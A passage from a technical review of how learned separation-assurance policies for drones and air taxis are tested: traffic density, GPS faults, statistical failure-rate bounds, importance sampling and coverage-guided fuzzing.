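| Brittain and colleagues | air taxis that follow their flight plans | no | the share of aircraft that cooperate |
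| Fremond and colleagues | drones, air taxis and crewed aircraft outside the service's control | no | quality of information, intent and the mix of traffic |
| The Dresden study | light aircraft with random motion | no | how unpredictable the intruder is |

Every drone in the Frisco fleets broadcasts its position and tries to keep clear of the others, so the fleets are cooperative in both of the usual senses. Most of their NMACs were still with the other company's drones, so two cooperative systems can fail together simply because they cooperate differently. A test plan that lists only aircraft without transmitters and aircraft that do not give way would miss this kind of failure.

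None of the five studies centres on an aircraft that never appears in the data. The closest case is the training with lost communication and defective sensors, where information about an aircraft goes missing or becomes unreliable. A glider without a transmitter is harder to handle because the software has no indication that information is missing.

No human pilot took part in any of the experiments. Bilgin and colleagues' simulator lets a person fly one of the vehicles, but they did not use that feature in their trials. They wanted every combination of methods to face identical traffic, and a person's flying varies from run to run.

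## Experiments with denser traffic and faulty position data

Separation can fail even when every aircraft runs the same software and is programmed to cooperate, because there may be more traffic than the policy can handle or the position data may be wrong.

### Why density matters beyond the number of pairs

Ten aircraft form 45 pairs and 30 aircraft form 435, so three times the traffic gives almost ten times as many pairs that could come too close. Two effects also change a policy's success rate per pair as traffic grows, so testers can't predict its failures in heavy traffic just by scaling up its failures in light traffic to match the number of pairs.

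A manoeuvre that resolves one conflict can create another, which researchers call the domino effect. Suppose drones follow one another along a route at 600 m intervals and must stay at least 500 m apart. One slows to let crossing traffic pass and drops back 200 m. The drone behind it is then only 400 m away unless it slows too, and slowing creates the same problem for the next drone. With 2 km between drones, the first manoeuvre would not have affected the drones behind.

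Nearby traffic can also leave an aircraft with no safe action. Two drones flying 900 m apart on a crossing route meet the required 500 m separation, but a third drone that crosses between them must pass within 450 m of at least one, whatever its speed. It has to wait unless the two widen the gap. If they ignore other traffic, the third drone and the queue behind it have to stop.

Groot, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Analysis of Safe Vertical Manoeuvring using Reinforcement Learning*, measured the domino effect among drones that climb or descend through layers of cruising traffic. There were about 55 drones per square kilometre (the paper swaps its two density units), and the cruising drones never gave way. They compared four learned policies with Modified Voltage Potential (MVP), a formula that treats an intruder as a repelling force and takes the shortest way out of a conflict.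 Every method reduced losses of separation but led to more conflicts than making no avoidance manoeuvres, because a drone that turns or slows down crosses the paths of more aircraft.

Two of the learned policies had a smaller increase in conflicts than MVP did with the same controls. They started to move away from other drones before there was any conflict, which MVP never does. One of the two, which controlled speed and heading, let a larger share of its conflicts turn into losses of separation than MVP did (0.33% against 0.15%) but had fewer losses overall, so it must have had fewer than half as many conflicts. A test that measured only the share of conflicts resolved would have wrongly ranked MVP higher.

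### Limiting demand before flight

In *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing*, Chen, Evans and colleagues tested how much traffic a learned policy can handle. They simulated air taxis on three routes at one altitude. Two routes merge, and the merged stream then crosses the third. The policy is a version of D2MAV-A. It controls only speed and acts every four seconds.

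A scheduler divides time at the merging point and at the crossing into 200-second windows and allows a fixed number of flights in each. If a flight would arrive in a full window, the scheduler holds it on the ground until it can arrive in a later one. Air traffic managers already use this method, called demand capacity balancing, for airliners.

The safety target was 0.94 mid-air collisions per 100,000 flight hours, a figure the researchers took from the US Department of Transportation's target for general aviation.

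| Flights allowed per 200 s | No separation software | Hand-written rules | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 75.5 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 84.3 | 10.3 | 0.90 |
| 7 | 122 | 115 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 113 | 242 | 3.70 |
| 9 | 145 | 371 | 23.9 |
| 11 | 156 | 673 | 32.4 |
| no limit | 206 | 908 | 196 |

*Estimated mid-air collisions per 100,000 flight hours, with a departure every 30 seconds on each route before any delay.*

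The learned policy met the target with up to seven flights per window, compared with four for the rules and one without any software. Going from seven flights to eleven raised the learned policy's collision rate 49-fold, while the rate for unmanaged traffic rose by about a quarter. With no limit on flights per window, the policy prevented only 5% of the collisions. The rules did worse than no software in heavy traffic, because aircraft slowed to their minimum speed, blocked the route and had no way left to avoid each other.

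Peaks in traffic seem to matter more than the average. With a departure every two minutes on each route, about five flights reach the crossing per window on average, already below the limit of seven. Yet enforcing the limit cut the learned policy's estimated collision rate from 30.9 to 0.51 per 100,000 hours. The average wait on the ground rose only from 3.5 to 20 seconds, so the scheduler mostly spread out occasional bunches of flights.

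At the highest demand, the average wait was 158 seconds, but each run had only about 30 flights, so this figure understates the delay under sustained demand. All three routes pass the crossing, so a departure every 30 seconds on each brings about 20 flights per window, and the scheduler lets through seven. If demand stayed at that level all day, the queue would keep growing, and in practice the operators would have to fly less.

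### What the collision estimate assumes

The simulation was too small to measure a rate of one collision in 100,000 hours, so Chen and colleagues counted near mid-air collisions (NMACs), defined here as aircraft coming within 150 m of each other, and multiplied the count by two factors. The first, about 0.005, is the chance that an NMAC is an actual collision, which they define as a separation of less than 10 m. The second, also 0.005, accounts for ACAS X, the last-moment layer of protection, which the simulation did not include. They assumed that it would prevent all but one in 200 of the remaining NMACs.

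The estimate of 0.66 implies about 0.26 NMACs per flight hour, or one every four flight hours. The count probably includes the same encounter several times, because unmanaged traffic had 467 approaches within 500 m per flight hour. That is over 2,000 in a run of about five flight hours, but 30 aircraft form only 435 pairs. Even allowing for this repetition, the separation policy would miss its target by a wide margin without the assumed 200-fold reduction.

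That factor came from a separate study of collision avoidance and may be too optimistic here. The adversarial searches found that three aircraft with ACAS X can reach a deadlock that two cannot, and encounters with three aircraft become more common as traffic gets denser. The two layers may also fail together, because a situation that leaves the separation policy without a safe action may leave little room to avoid a collision at the last moment.

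The scheduler also has weaknesses. It assigns windows assuming that flights arrive on time, but the learned policy changes their speeds, so some arrive in a window that is already full. It also counts only booked flights. A light aircraft without a booked slot uses up capacity without appearing in the schedule, and increasing the number of flights from seven to eight was enough to miss the target. Chen and colleagues did not simulate such traffic, and every aircraft in their tests had full information about the others.

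### Training in heavy traffic

Limiting demand also helped during training. With six flights per window, the policy settled after about 30,000 practice runs, while with eight it was still searching at up to 120,000. With no limit, training failed to produce a safe policy. Chen and colleagues warn that in very dense traffic a policy may learn to make every aircraft hover, or even to make aircraft collide early to avoid further penalties.

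Their reward helps explain the second outcome. An aircraft stuck 200 m from another loses 0.06 points at every four-second step, while an aircraft in an NMAC loses 1 point and is removed from the simulation. After 17 steps, a little over a minute, the aircraft has lost more points by staying close than it would have lost in an NMAC.

*Analysis of the impact of traffic density on training of reinforcement learning* (Groot, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, 2024) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. The experiments used the same kind of layered airspace, with densities from 25 to 300 drones per square nautical mile and one extra policy trained at 2,000. Policies trained in denser traffic did better in lighter traffic than policies trained in that lighter traffic. This is probably because losses of separation are rare at low density, so most of the network's training experience there doesn't help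 it learn to avoid them. The researchers recommend training in harder traffic than the system will meet, even if it is unrealistic.

The two findings are compatible. In the layered airspace, only about 5% of the drones run the learned policy and the rest fly straight at constant speed, so extra traffic gives the policy more practice without making the neighbours less predictable. In the air taxi study, by contrast, every aircraft is learning at the same time. Chen and colleagues also followed a mild version of the same advice by training their chosen policy with ten flights per window, and it met the target with seven.

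The layered experiments also included unresponsive traffic, since every cruising drone behaved non-cooperatively, though it was visible to the others. The learned policies still reduced losses of separation. The network that did poorly against airliners holding their speed had not been trained with unresponsive traffic.

### Carrying a policy over to new routes

A policy trained on one set of routes may fail on another. Aziz and Wei trained their transformer on two routes that crossed at random angles in a circular sector about 60 nautical miles across. They tested it on three layouts not used in training: three routes merging at one point, the same merge followed by a crossing, and random routes with one turn each.

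| Layout | Preferred speeds | Transformer | Attention-only network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two crossing routes (training) | 60 to 120 knots | 1,016 s | 2,191 s |
| Three routes merging | 110 knots | 30 s | 225 s |
| Merge, then crossing | 110 knots | 97 s | 556 s |
| Random routes | 60 to 120 knots | 1,569 s | 1,486 s |

*Average time in loss of separation per run, summed over all pairs of aircraft. The transformer is the version with one layer, which the researchers preferred.*

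Both networks spent far less time in loss of separation on the first two new layouts than on the routes they had trained on, which suggests that those layouts were easier. One reason may be that all aircraft on them preferred the same speed, so a fast aircraft rarely caught up with a slow one. The random routes kept the mixture of speeds, and the transformer did worse on them than in training. The study therefore shows that the policy does not depend on memorising one layout, but it gives weaker evidence that the policy can handle a harder one. A second policy trained directly on each test layout would have been a useful comparison.

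The study also groups results by the peak number of aircraft in the sector. On the two merging layouts, the transformer's time in loss of separation grew about sixfold between runs with 6 to 10 aircraft and runs with 11 or more. If those groups typically had 8 and 14 aircraft, the number of aircraft pairs roughly tripled, so this time grew faster than the number of pairs, as expected from the domino effect.

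None of the tests went beyond the traffic density used in training. Aziz and Wei sampled between 1 and 20 aircraft for training and for the merging layouts, and at most 10 for the random routes, with the same range of spacing throughout. The results cover new routes but not heavier traffic, where the policy would need further tests before use.

### What an evaluation fixes in advance

The design of any simulation settles some questions before the first run. *Simulation Framework for Tactical Separation Assurance Service using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yarramreddy, de Alvear Cárdenas and colleagues, 2025) provides a clear example because it lists most of the design choices behind a NASA framework. The framework connects a learned policy to Fe3, NASA's fast simulator for low-altitude traffic, and rewards the policy for resolving conflicts with little extra energy.

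| Choice | Setting | Consequence for the results |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | two drones | no domino effect, and no drone caught between others |
| Who manoeuvres | only the drone with the policy | the intruder never helps and never makes a matching mistake |
| Height | the same for both | climbing or descending intruders do not occur |
| Available actions | heading changes of up to 45 degrees | no evidence about speed advice |
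| Detection | any drone within 6,000 m | a silent intruder never occurs |
| Time limit | a penalty if the conflict remains 60 seconds before collision | no evidence about last-moment escapes |

The detection range always gives the policy at least two and a half minutes to prevent a collision, compared with 12 to 16 seconds for the delivery drones in the example with a crossing light aircraft. Each drone starts 4,000 m from the point where the routes cross and flies at 20 metres per second, so the drones would collide after 200 seconds. On the most head-on courses, they start almost 7,900 m apart and come within range about 150 seconds before the collision. A good result in this framework would therefore be weak evidence of how a drone with short-range detection would perform.

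Yarramreddy and colleagues present their first results only as a check that the framework works. They trained the policy on 150 generated encounters and tested it after each pass on the same 100 separate encounters. The share of resolved conflicts rose early and stayed high, but the policy was still improving after 50 passes. The framework stops recording the closest distance between aircraft once it marks a conflict as resolved, so that measure would not reflect a later mistake.

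All these settings are reasonable for a first experiment, but a success rate quoted without them is hard to interpret. "99% of conflicts resolved" could describe two drones with minutes to spare or thirty aircraft at a crowded crossing.

### Position faults as a game

All the experiments above use correct positions. Drones usually get their position from satellite navigation such as GPS, and signals that bounce off tall buildings can cause errors of 10 to 60 m. An attacker can also send false signals (spoofing). Each drone broadcasts the position its receiver calculates, so an error in one drone's position also reaches every drone nearby.

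*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) treats these faults as a zero-sum game between the policy and an adversary. Each second, with probability R, the adversary replaces the true traffic picture that the policy would receive with a false one. It can change each aircraft's position by up to 60 m along each of two axes, its speed by up to 2 m/s and its heading by up to 5 degrees.

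Finding the worst false picture by trial and error would be slow, because the adversary needs a new one at every step. Zongo and colleagues derived a formula for it from V, the critic's estimate of the total reward to expect from a state S. They assume that V changes along a straight line within the allowed range. The worst picture is then

Ξ = S − κ × sign(∇V(S))

where κ lists the largest allowed error for each number in the picture, and ∇V is the slope of V with respect to each of those numbers. The adversary changes every number by its full allowance, in whichever direction lowers V.

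Suppose V rises by 0.002 for every metre that a neighbour's reported position moves east, and falls by 0.05 for every extra metre per second in its reported speed. The adversary reports the neighbour 60 metres too far west and 2 metres per second too fast, so V falls by 60 × 0.002 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.22. One calculation of the slopes is enough, however many aircraft are nearby.

### What the formula leaves out

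The straight-line assumption holds best for small faults. Zongo and colleagues prove that, for a smooth V, the approximation error grows at most with the square of the fault's size. Their critic consists of many flat pieces instead of a smooth surface, and the formula is exact only if all the allowed pictures lie on one piece. The allowed faults are also large compared with the distances that matter. Errors of 60 m along both axes shift an aircraft's reported position by 85 m, so the distance between two aircraft can be wrong by up to 170 m, while an NMAC in this study is a separation of less than 100 m. The slope of V could easily change over that range, and a worse picture than the formula's may exist.

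A more basic limitation is that the adversary looks for the false picture with the lowest value, which is generally one that makes the traffic look more dangerous than it is. False alarms do harm, since a drone that brakes for no reason may end up in the path of the one behind it. But a spoofer who wants a collision would do better to make an approaching drone look safely distant, and the formula does not cover that kind of deception. Covering it would require the adversary to judge each false picture by how the resulting action would turn out in the true situation.

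The researchers also prove a limit on how much the faults can reduce expected reward. The limit grows in proportion to R and also depends on B, a measure of how differently the policy acts on true and faulty position data. With R at 0.35 and B at 0.01, the limit is almost five times the largest value any state can have, so it does not rule out any possible loss. A much smaller B would make the limit useful, but the paper does not report B for the trained policy. The limit also concerns only expected reward, so formal guarantees about collisions need other methods.

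### Results by level of corruption

Zongo and colleagues first trained an ordinary policy on correct data, then a robust one against the adversary, with R between 0 and 0.5. Two extra penalties discouraged the robust policy from acting very differently on correct and false data and from drifting from the ordinary policy when the data was correct. The test airspace had two routes of about 10 km that cross and later merge.

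| Probability of a false picture each second | Ordinary policy | Robust policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | near 0 | near 0 |
| 0.25 | near 0 | near 0 |
| 0.35 | rising steeply | near 0 |
| 0.95 | about 18 | about 5 |

*NMACs per episode, averaged over 100 episodes.*

The policy needed both penalties. Without the penalty for departing from its predecessor, it had many NMACs even with correct data. Without the penalty for inconsistent actions, its performance deteriorated sharply once R exceeded about 0.5.

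The ordinary policy coped even when a quarter of its pictures were false, probably in part because the faults are independent from one second to the next. A drone that brakes wrongly can correct itself as soon as it gets a true picture. With R at 0.25, the chance that five given pictures in a row are all false is about 1 in 1,000. That chance rises to about 1 in 200 at 0.35 and 77% at 0.95.

Real faults can persist over time. In a drag-off attack, the spoofer first copies the genuine signal and then slowly moves the reported position away from the true one. At 2 metres per second, the reported position is wrong by 120 m after a minute, which is more than the NMAC distance, although no single step looks suspicious. Zongo and colleagues say that their adversary does not cover such attacks, and they expect the robust policy's advantage to shrink as an attack becomes more persistent. A spoofer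 could also exceed the 60 m limit, which comes from errors measured among buildings.

The "up to 35%" result therefore refers to isolated seconds of bad data. It does not mean that the system stays safe while 35% of drones are under attack. The paper also cites spoofing success rates of 5% to 40% in field trials, but those measure how often an attack works, not R.

### Does training with noise help?

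In a less encouraging result from the Netherlands, Vlaskin, Rahman and colleagues (2025) found that training with position errors made only a minor difference to losses of separation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Drone Conflict Resolution Under Uncertainty* compares a policy trained with correct positions to one trained with normally distributed random errors. Both policies could change speed and heading, though they mostly resolved conflicts by changing speed alone. Both consistently had fewer losses than MVP, the repelling-force formula, so the advantage seems to come more from the learned approach itself than from practice with bad data.

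The two studies test different faults. Random errors partly cancel out, whereas the adversarial errors are chosen so that they all lower V. Zongo and colleagues' network receives up to 12 position coordinates, two for the drone itself and two for each of five neighbours. If V is equally sensitive to all of them, a 60 m error in each coordinate, in the worst direction, has the same effect as a 720 m error in one coordinate. Random errors with a standard deviation of 30 m typically have the same effect as an error of about 100 m in one coordinate, roughly a seventh as much.

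The results also agree under the mildest conditions. In the spoofing study, the ordinary and robust policies were about equally safe with up to a quarter of the pictures false, and differed only under heavier corruption. Random noise may not have been severe enough to reveal a difference between the Dutch policies.

It is unclear whether training against a worst-case adversary is better than training with random noise, because Zongo and colleagues compared their robust policy only with one trained on correct data. The tests by Fremond and colleagues cannot answer this either, since they changed the traffic as well as the data. A fair test would train one policy on correct data, one with random noise and one with worst-case faults, then test each under all three conditions and under a slow drift.

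Whether drones share a position error can matter more than the size of the error. If every drone in a street reports a position 60 m too far north, the distances between them are still correct and the policy can separate them normally. If only one drone has that error, the others avoid its reported position instead of its actual one. A test that specifies only an average error in metres does not distinguish between these cases.

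## Failure rates and test coverage: how much simulation is enough

If a system passes every simulated test, and the tests are a random sample of realistic traffic, statistical methods can be used to estimate how often it will fail in service. They cannot identify situations that the sample leaves out, even with a million more tests of the same kind.

### Fitting an encounter model

Testers draw random encounters from an encounter model. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, the US models that preceded ACAS X came from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. Researchers picked out the pairs of aircraft that came close, recorded variables such as altitude and speed, and fitted a joint probability distribution to them.

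The distribution is a Bayesian network, a set of linked probability tables. One table might give a 30% chance that an aircraft is above 10,000 feet, and another might give the chance of each speed for aircraft above that height, so the simulated aircraft fly faster at high altitude, as real ones do. The model Lee and colleagues used for ACAS X contains two such networks. One describes the positions and directions of the two aircraft at their closest point, and the other how the pilots' commands change from one time step to the next.

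Simulating aircraft that carry transponders and talk to air traffic control requires a *correlated* model, which generates both tracks jointly because a controller's instructions link them. For aircraft under visual flight rules, researchers use an *uncorrelated* model, which generates each track separately and then combines two of them into an encounter. Versions exist for gliders, balloons, airships and ultralights, many of which carry no transponder. Because the tracks are independent, these models can represent a glider pilot who never sees the other aircraft, but not one who sees it late and swerves.

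Fewer small drone flights have been recorded, so some models of them use infrastructure maps instead of radar data. Weinert, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Representative Small UAS Trajectories for Encounter Modeling*, note that regulators and standards bodies have relied heavily on random simulation with such models. For aircraft that are not yet flying in large numbers, modellers have to use expert judgement.

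Two features of these models limit their use for learned separation. They generate pairs of aircraft shortly before a possible collision, whereas a separation policy acts minutes earlier and among dozens of aircraft. They are also fitted to traffic that human controllers were managing, so the encounters those controllers prevented hardly appear in the recordings. Software that replaces the controllers will have to handle those encounters. Most studies of learned separation use no fitted model and instead simulate aircraft entering a few routes at random intervals, so their failure rates are measured on invented traffic.

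### The risk ratio

Researchers usually summarize such simulations with the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) with the system divided by the probability without it. Lee and colleagues report risk ratios of 0.0028 for ACAS X and 0.008 for TCAS over 1.5 million encounters between two equipped aircraft. ACAS X therefore had about a third as many NMACs as TCAS, and it also alerted less often.

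The ratio depends on the encounters and on whether the other aircraft also carries TCAS. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* cites an earlier analysis in which TCAS cut the risk about 62-fold when both aircraft carried it and the pilots responded. That is a ratio of 0.016, twice the value from Lee and colleagues. With only one aircraft equipped, the reduction was about eightfold, so the remaining risk was almost eight times as high.

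A risk ratio also doesn't show where the remaining NMACs come from. Suppose 100 encounters end in an NMAC without the software and 5 do with it. The software may have failed to resolve 5 of the original 100, or it may have resolved all 100 and caused 5 new NMACs in encounters that would have been safe without it. The ratio is 0.05 in both cases, but an operator would want to know whether the software's advice had caused any of the NMACs.

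The NMAC rate that corresponds to a given risk ratio depends on the traffic. At a ratio of 0.05, one NMAC in 100 encounters without the system becomes one in 2,000 with it, and one in 10 becomes one in 200. Calculating a rate per flight hour also requires the number of encounters per hour, which has to come from real or forecast traffic.

### Estimating a rate from random tests

Monte Carlo simulation estimates the failure rate as the number of failures divided by the number of tests. With k failures, the typical error is about 1/√k of the estimate, so a tester needs about 100 failures for an error of 10%. That takes about 590,000 encounters at the rate in the ACAS X simulations, 1.7 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, and 100 billion at a rate of one in a billion.

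Good systems often produce no failures at all in the available number of tests. Suppose the system fails with probability p in each test, independently of the others. The chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% limit is the value of p that would make a clean result only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, fewer than one in 20 sets of n tests would have no failures.

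In Brittain and Wei's 2019 study, no aircraft lost separation in 200 runs at the merging point. The true rate of such losses could still be as high as 1.5% per run, or one run in 67. With one failure in n tests, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n. One pair seems to have lost separation in the study's sector with two intersections, so the rate there could be as high as 2.4%. Showing that a rate is below one in ten million takes about 30 million tests without a failure.

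*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) uses Hoeffding's inequality to derive a different upper limit on the failure rate when no test fails. The inequality holds for averages of any bounded quantity and does not use the fact that there were no failures. After 200 clean tests it gives a limit of 9.6% instead of 1.5%, and a limit of one in ten million would require about 180 trillion tests. The survey also describes a Bayesian method, in which the tester starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it after each test. If the tester starts by treating every rate as equally likely, the limit after n clean tests is again almost exactly 3/n.

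### What counts as a test, and how good a system must be to pass

If a system completes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Two hundred runs with 30 aircraft each contain 6,000 flights, but those flights are not independent, because the aircraft in a run affect one another and one early mistake can cause several losses of separation. Setting n to 6,000 instead of 200 would make the system look 30 times safer than the evidence supports.

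A system is likely to pass such a test only if its true failure rate is far below the limit. A system whose true rate is half the limit has a 22% chance of completing n tests without a failure. For a 95% chance, the true rate must be about 60 times lower than the limit. Testers who expect a few failures can plan a larger test that allows for them.

The air taxi study by Chen and colleagues aimed for fewer than 0.94 collisions per 100,000 flight hours. Demonstrating this by the 3/n rule takes about 320,000 flight hours without a collision, or 64,000 runs of five flight hours each. A fast simulator could probably run that many, but the simulation would have to include the collision avoidance system that the target relies on. The standard for airliners is much harder to demonstrate. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* gives a rate of about one mid-air collision in 650 million jet flight hours,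 with 75 million hours flown each year. Demonstrating that rate only from flights without a collision would take 26 years of the world's jet traffic.

These limits apply only to encounters that the model can generate. Suppose 30 million tests without a failure put the failure rate below one in ten million, but the model includes no gliders without transponders. If one real encounter in 1,000 involves such a glider, and the software fails in 1% of those, the true failure rate is at least one in 100,000. That is 100 times the limit, even though the limit was calculated correctly for the encounters in the model.

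### Importance sampling

Testers can reduce the number of simulations with importance sampling, the reweighting that Lipkis and Agogino used in their runway test. Let p(x) be the true probability of a sequence of events x, and q(x) its probability in the biased simulation. The estimate from N runs is

failure rate ≈ (1/N) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over all runs that failed

Suppose an intruder turns late in one encounter out of 1,000, and the software fails in 30% of those encounters and in no others. The true failure rate is 3 in 10,000. In 10,000 ordinary runs, a tester would see about 10 late turns and 3 failures, too few for a good estimate. If the intruder instead turns late in half of the 10,000 runs, the software fails about 1,500 times. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the weighted total is 3 and the estimate is again 3 in 10,000. The typical error of this estimate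 is about 2.4%. Ordinary simulation would need nearly six million runs to be as accurate.

The method works less well for failures the tester did not anticipate. Suppose the software also fails in one ordinary encounter out of 10,000, which brings the true rate to 4 in 10,000. The biased test contains only 5,000 ordinary encounters, and there is a 61% chance that none of them fails. The tester would then report a rate of 3 in 10,000 with a stated error of 2.4%, but the estimate would be a quarter too low. If one ordinary encounter does fail, it has a weight of 2 and raises the estimate to 5 in 10,000.

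Corso and colleagues list two warning signs of a badly chosen bias: large weights and a small *effective sample size*, the number of ordinary runs that the weighted runs are equivalent to. Neither appears here, since no weight exceeds 2 and the effective sample size is about 5,000 out of 10,000. But the 3/n rule does reveal the problem, because 5,000 ordinary encounters without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 6 in 10,000, twice the whole reported estimate.

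In theory, a perfect bias would produce only failures, each in proportion to its true probability, and a single run would give the exact failure rate. Corso and colleagues point out that nobody can construct this bias, because its formula contains the failure rate that the tester is trying to find.

### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method, which Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn describe in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation* as adaptive importance sampling, approaches that ideal bias in steps. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) applies it to self-driving cars. In each round, the method simulates a batch of runs, keeps the most dangerous 1% to 20%, and refits the biased distribution to them.

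In this example, the intruder's turn rate towards another aircraft is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 degree per second. The software fails if the turn rate exceeds 4 degrees per second, which happens about once in 32,000 encounters. The tester keeps the most dangerous tenth of each batch of encounters and adjusts only the mean of the distribution.

| Round | Average turn rate in the batch | Most dangerous tenth starts at | Average for the next round |
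|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 4.6 (cut-off held at 4) | 4.2 |

*Invented figures, in degrees per second.*

After three rounds, about 59% of new runs end in failure, and weighting them gives an estimate of the failure rate. The refitting also uses the weights, so the curve moves towards the more likely dangerous turns rather than just the sharpest ones.

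The weights can vary widely in long encounters because each run's weight is the product of the weights of its steps. If each of 100 steps contributes a factor of either 0.9 or 1.1, the possible weights range from about 0.00003 to 14,000, and a few runs can determine almost the entire estimate. Chan and Kroese, in *Improved Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, report that this makes the standard method unreliable in some problems with many variables, and they propose a variant that avoids the deterioration. A simulation of 30 aircraft that each act every 12 seconds has thousands of variables.

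A single bell curve also fits badly if failures occur in separate groups. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares failures generated by the cross-entropy method with a large set from random simulation. In one driving scenario, the method missed two regions where failures were common. It also tended to produce failures that were rare in the random simulations, perhaps because a curve wide enough to reach two groups also covers the space between them.

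### Three failure rates for one truck

A recent road study shows how little we can learn about accidents from an adversary's success rate. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck while a car cut in ahead of it. They added errors to the truck's estimate of the car's position and chose those errors in three ways, one of them adaptive stress testing (AST).

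| How the errors were chosen | Test runs | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| at random | 2,000 | 0% |
| by a network trained to sample varied failures | 300 | 3.1% |
| by AST | 300 | 94.6% |

Every row used the same truck, manoeuvre and assumed sensor. By the 3/n rule, the random tests put the collision rate below 0.15% per cut-in under the assumed errors. The other two figures are failure rates from a search that made dangerous errors more common, and they are not corrected for that increase.

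That correction is at least possible for the truck, because the study assigns a probability to every position error. The stress tests by Guo and colleagues assign no probabilities to an adversarial aircraft's actions. Their single trained adversary lost separation from a tested aircraft in about 92% of episodes. Reweighting cannot convert this into a rate in service, which would first require knowing how often such an aircraft enters a sector. If one entered in 1 of every 10,000 episodes and always flew like the adversary, there would be one loss of separation in about 11,000 episodes. The actual frequency would have to come from incident records, because the simulation does not include it.

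Warner and colleagues also separated unavoidable collisions from errors by the planner, which the aircraft stress tests did not do. They calculated the braking needed to prevent each of the nine collisions in the middle row. In four cases it was more than the truck's brakes could deliver, and they attributed the other five to the planner. Their treatment of sensor errors would also carry over to aircraft. They assumed the largest errors a specification would allow instead of measuring a particular sensor, reasoning that any sensor that meets the specification should do at least as well.

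### Counting what the tests have tried

No test programme can cover every possible sequence of actions. An aircraft that picks one of three actions every 12 seconds makes 100 choices in 20 minutes, which gives 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible sequences. A computer that had simulated a billion of these every second since the Big Bang would have covered less than one in 10²⁰ of them. For 30 such aircraft, the number of joint sequences has more than 1,400 digits.

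Most of these sequences are practically the same, though. Slowing down one step earlier and speeding up one step later usually doesn't change which aircraft reaches the crossing first. Any measure of coverage has to group similar tests, so it depends on someone's judgement about which differences matter.

The simplest measure of coverage is whether the tests include every value of each condition, such as traffic density, minimum speed and number of silent aircraft. This can miss failures that need two conditions at once. With eight conditions of four values each, there are 65,536 full combinations but only 448 pairs of values. Each test contains 28 pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can include every pair. Those tests may still never combine dense traffic, a narrow speed range and an aircraft that ignores others, even though they include each pair of these. Including every combination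 of three values takes at least 64 tests, and usually more.

For conditions on a continuous scale, Corso and colleagues measure coverage by laying a grid over the range and averaging the distance from each grid point to the nearest test, with each distance capped at the grid spacing. The smaller the average, the higher the coverage. If a tester tries minimum speeds of 160, 190 and 200 knots out of a range from 160 to 280, coverage is 47% on a grid with a point every 30 knots. The same three tests give 30% on a grid with a point every 15 knots, so a coverage percentage means little unless the grid spacing is also given.

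Testers can also measure which traffic situations the simulations have covered. Describing an aircraft and its five nearest neighbours by their speeds and positions along their routes takes 12 numbers. Dividing the range of each number into ten bands gives a trillion cells, and a billion runs of 100 steps could visit at most a tenth of them. Many of the cells are also unreachable, so nobody knows what full coverage would be. Testers can instead stop when more tests barely increase coverage. But coverage can also level off because the simulator lacks variety. If simulated intruders never turn, for example, coverage can level off even though the system has never been tested against a turning intruder.

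For neural networks, testers can also count the neurons that at least one test has activated. A few busy episodes may be enough to activate nearly all of them, but 256 neurons that can each be on or off have about 10⁷⁷ possible patterns of activity. These patterns seem to be more informative than counts. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021), in *MDPFuzz*, compared the neuron activity of five kinds of trained model in runs that ended in a crash and in normal runs, and found a clear boundary between the two. Random changes to the starting conditions mostly produced activity that looked normal. A detector based on the patterns would rank a randomly chosen abnormal state above a normal one at least 78% of the time.

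A network's odd outputs are a poor proxy for system failures. Pang and colleagues made a driving policy steer hard left or right in 1% of its decisions, and it had no collisions in 1,000 runs. Even when they replaced half its decisions, it crashed in only 11.5% of runs. A policy that makes a new decision every few seconds has many chances to recover, so testers need to follow each run to its end.

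| What testers count | What high coverage can still miss |
|---|---|
| settings, one at a time | failures that need two conditions together |
| combinations of settings | failures that need one more condition, or a certain order of events |
| states visited | situations the simulator never produces |
| neurons activated | dangerous patterns among neurons that have all been active before |

### Letting coverage guide the search

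MDPFuzz, a tool built by Pang and colleagues, uses coverage to decide what to test next. Like other fuzzing methods, it makes small random changes to test inputs and keeps the promising ones. It changes the starting conditions of a run and records the sequence of states that follows. It keeps the new start for further changes if the change lowered the run's reward, or if the sequence is "fresh", meaning unlike earlier ones. To measure freshness, it fits a sum of bell curves to the earlier sequences and calculates the value of that sum at the new sequence. A lower value means a fresher sequence.

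One test of MDPFuzz used a neural-network version of ACAS Xu, the member of the ACAS X family for unmanned aircraft. In 12 hours, MDPFuzz tried about 161,500 starting positions and found about 136 collisions. Without the freshness measure, the search stopped finding collisions after about four hours, whereas with it the search found 37 more in the remaining eight.

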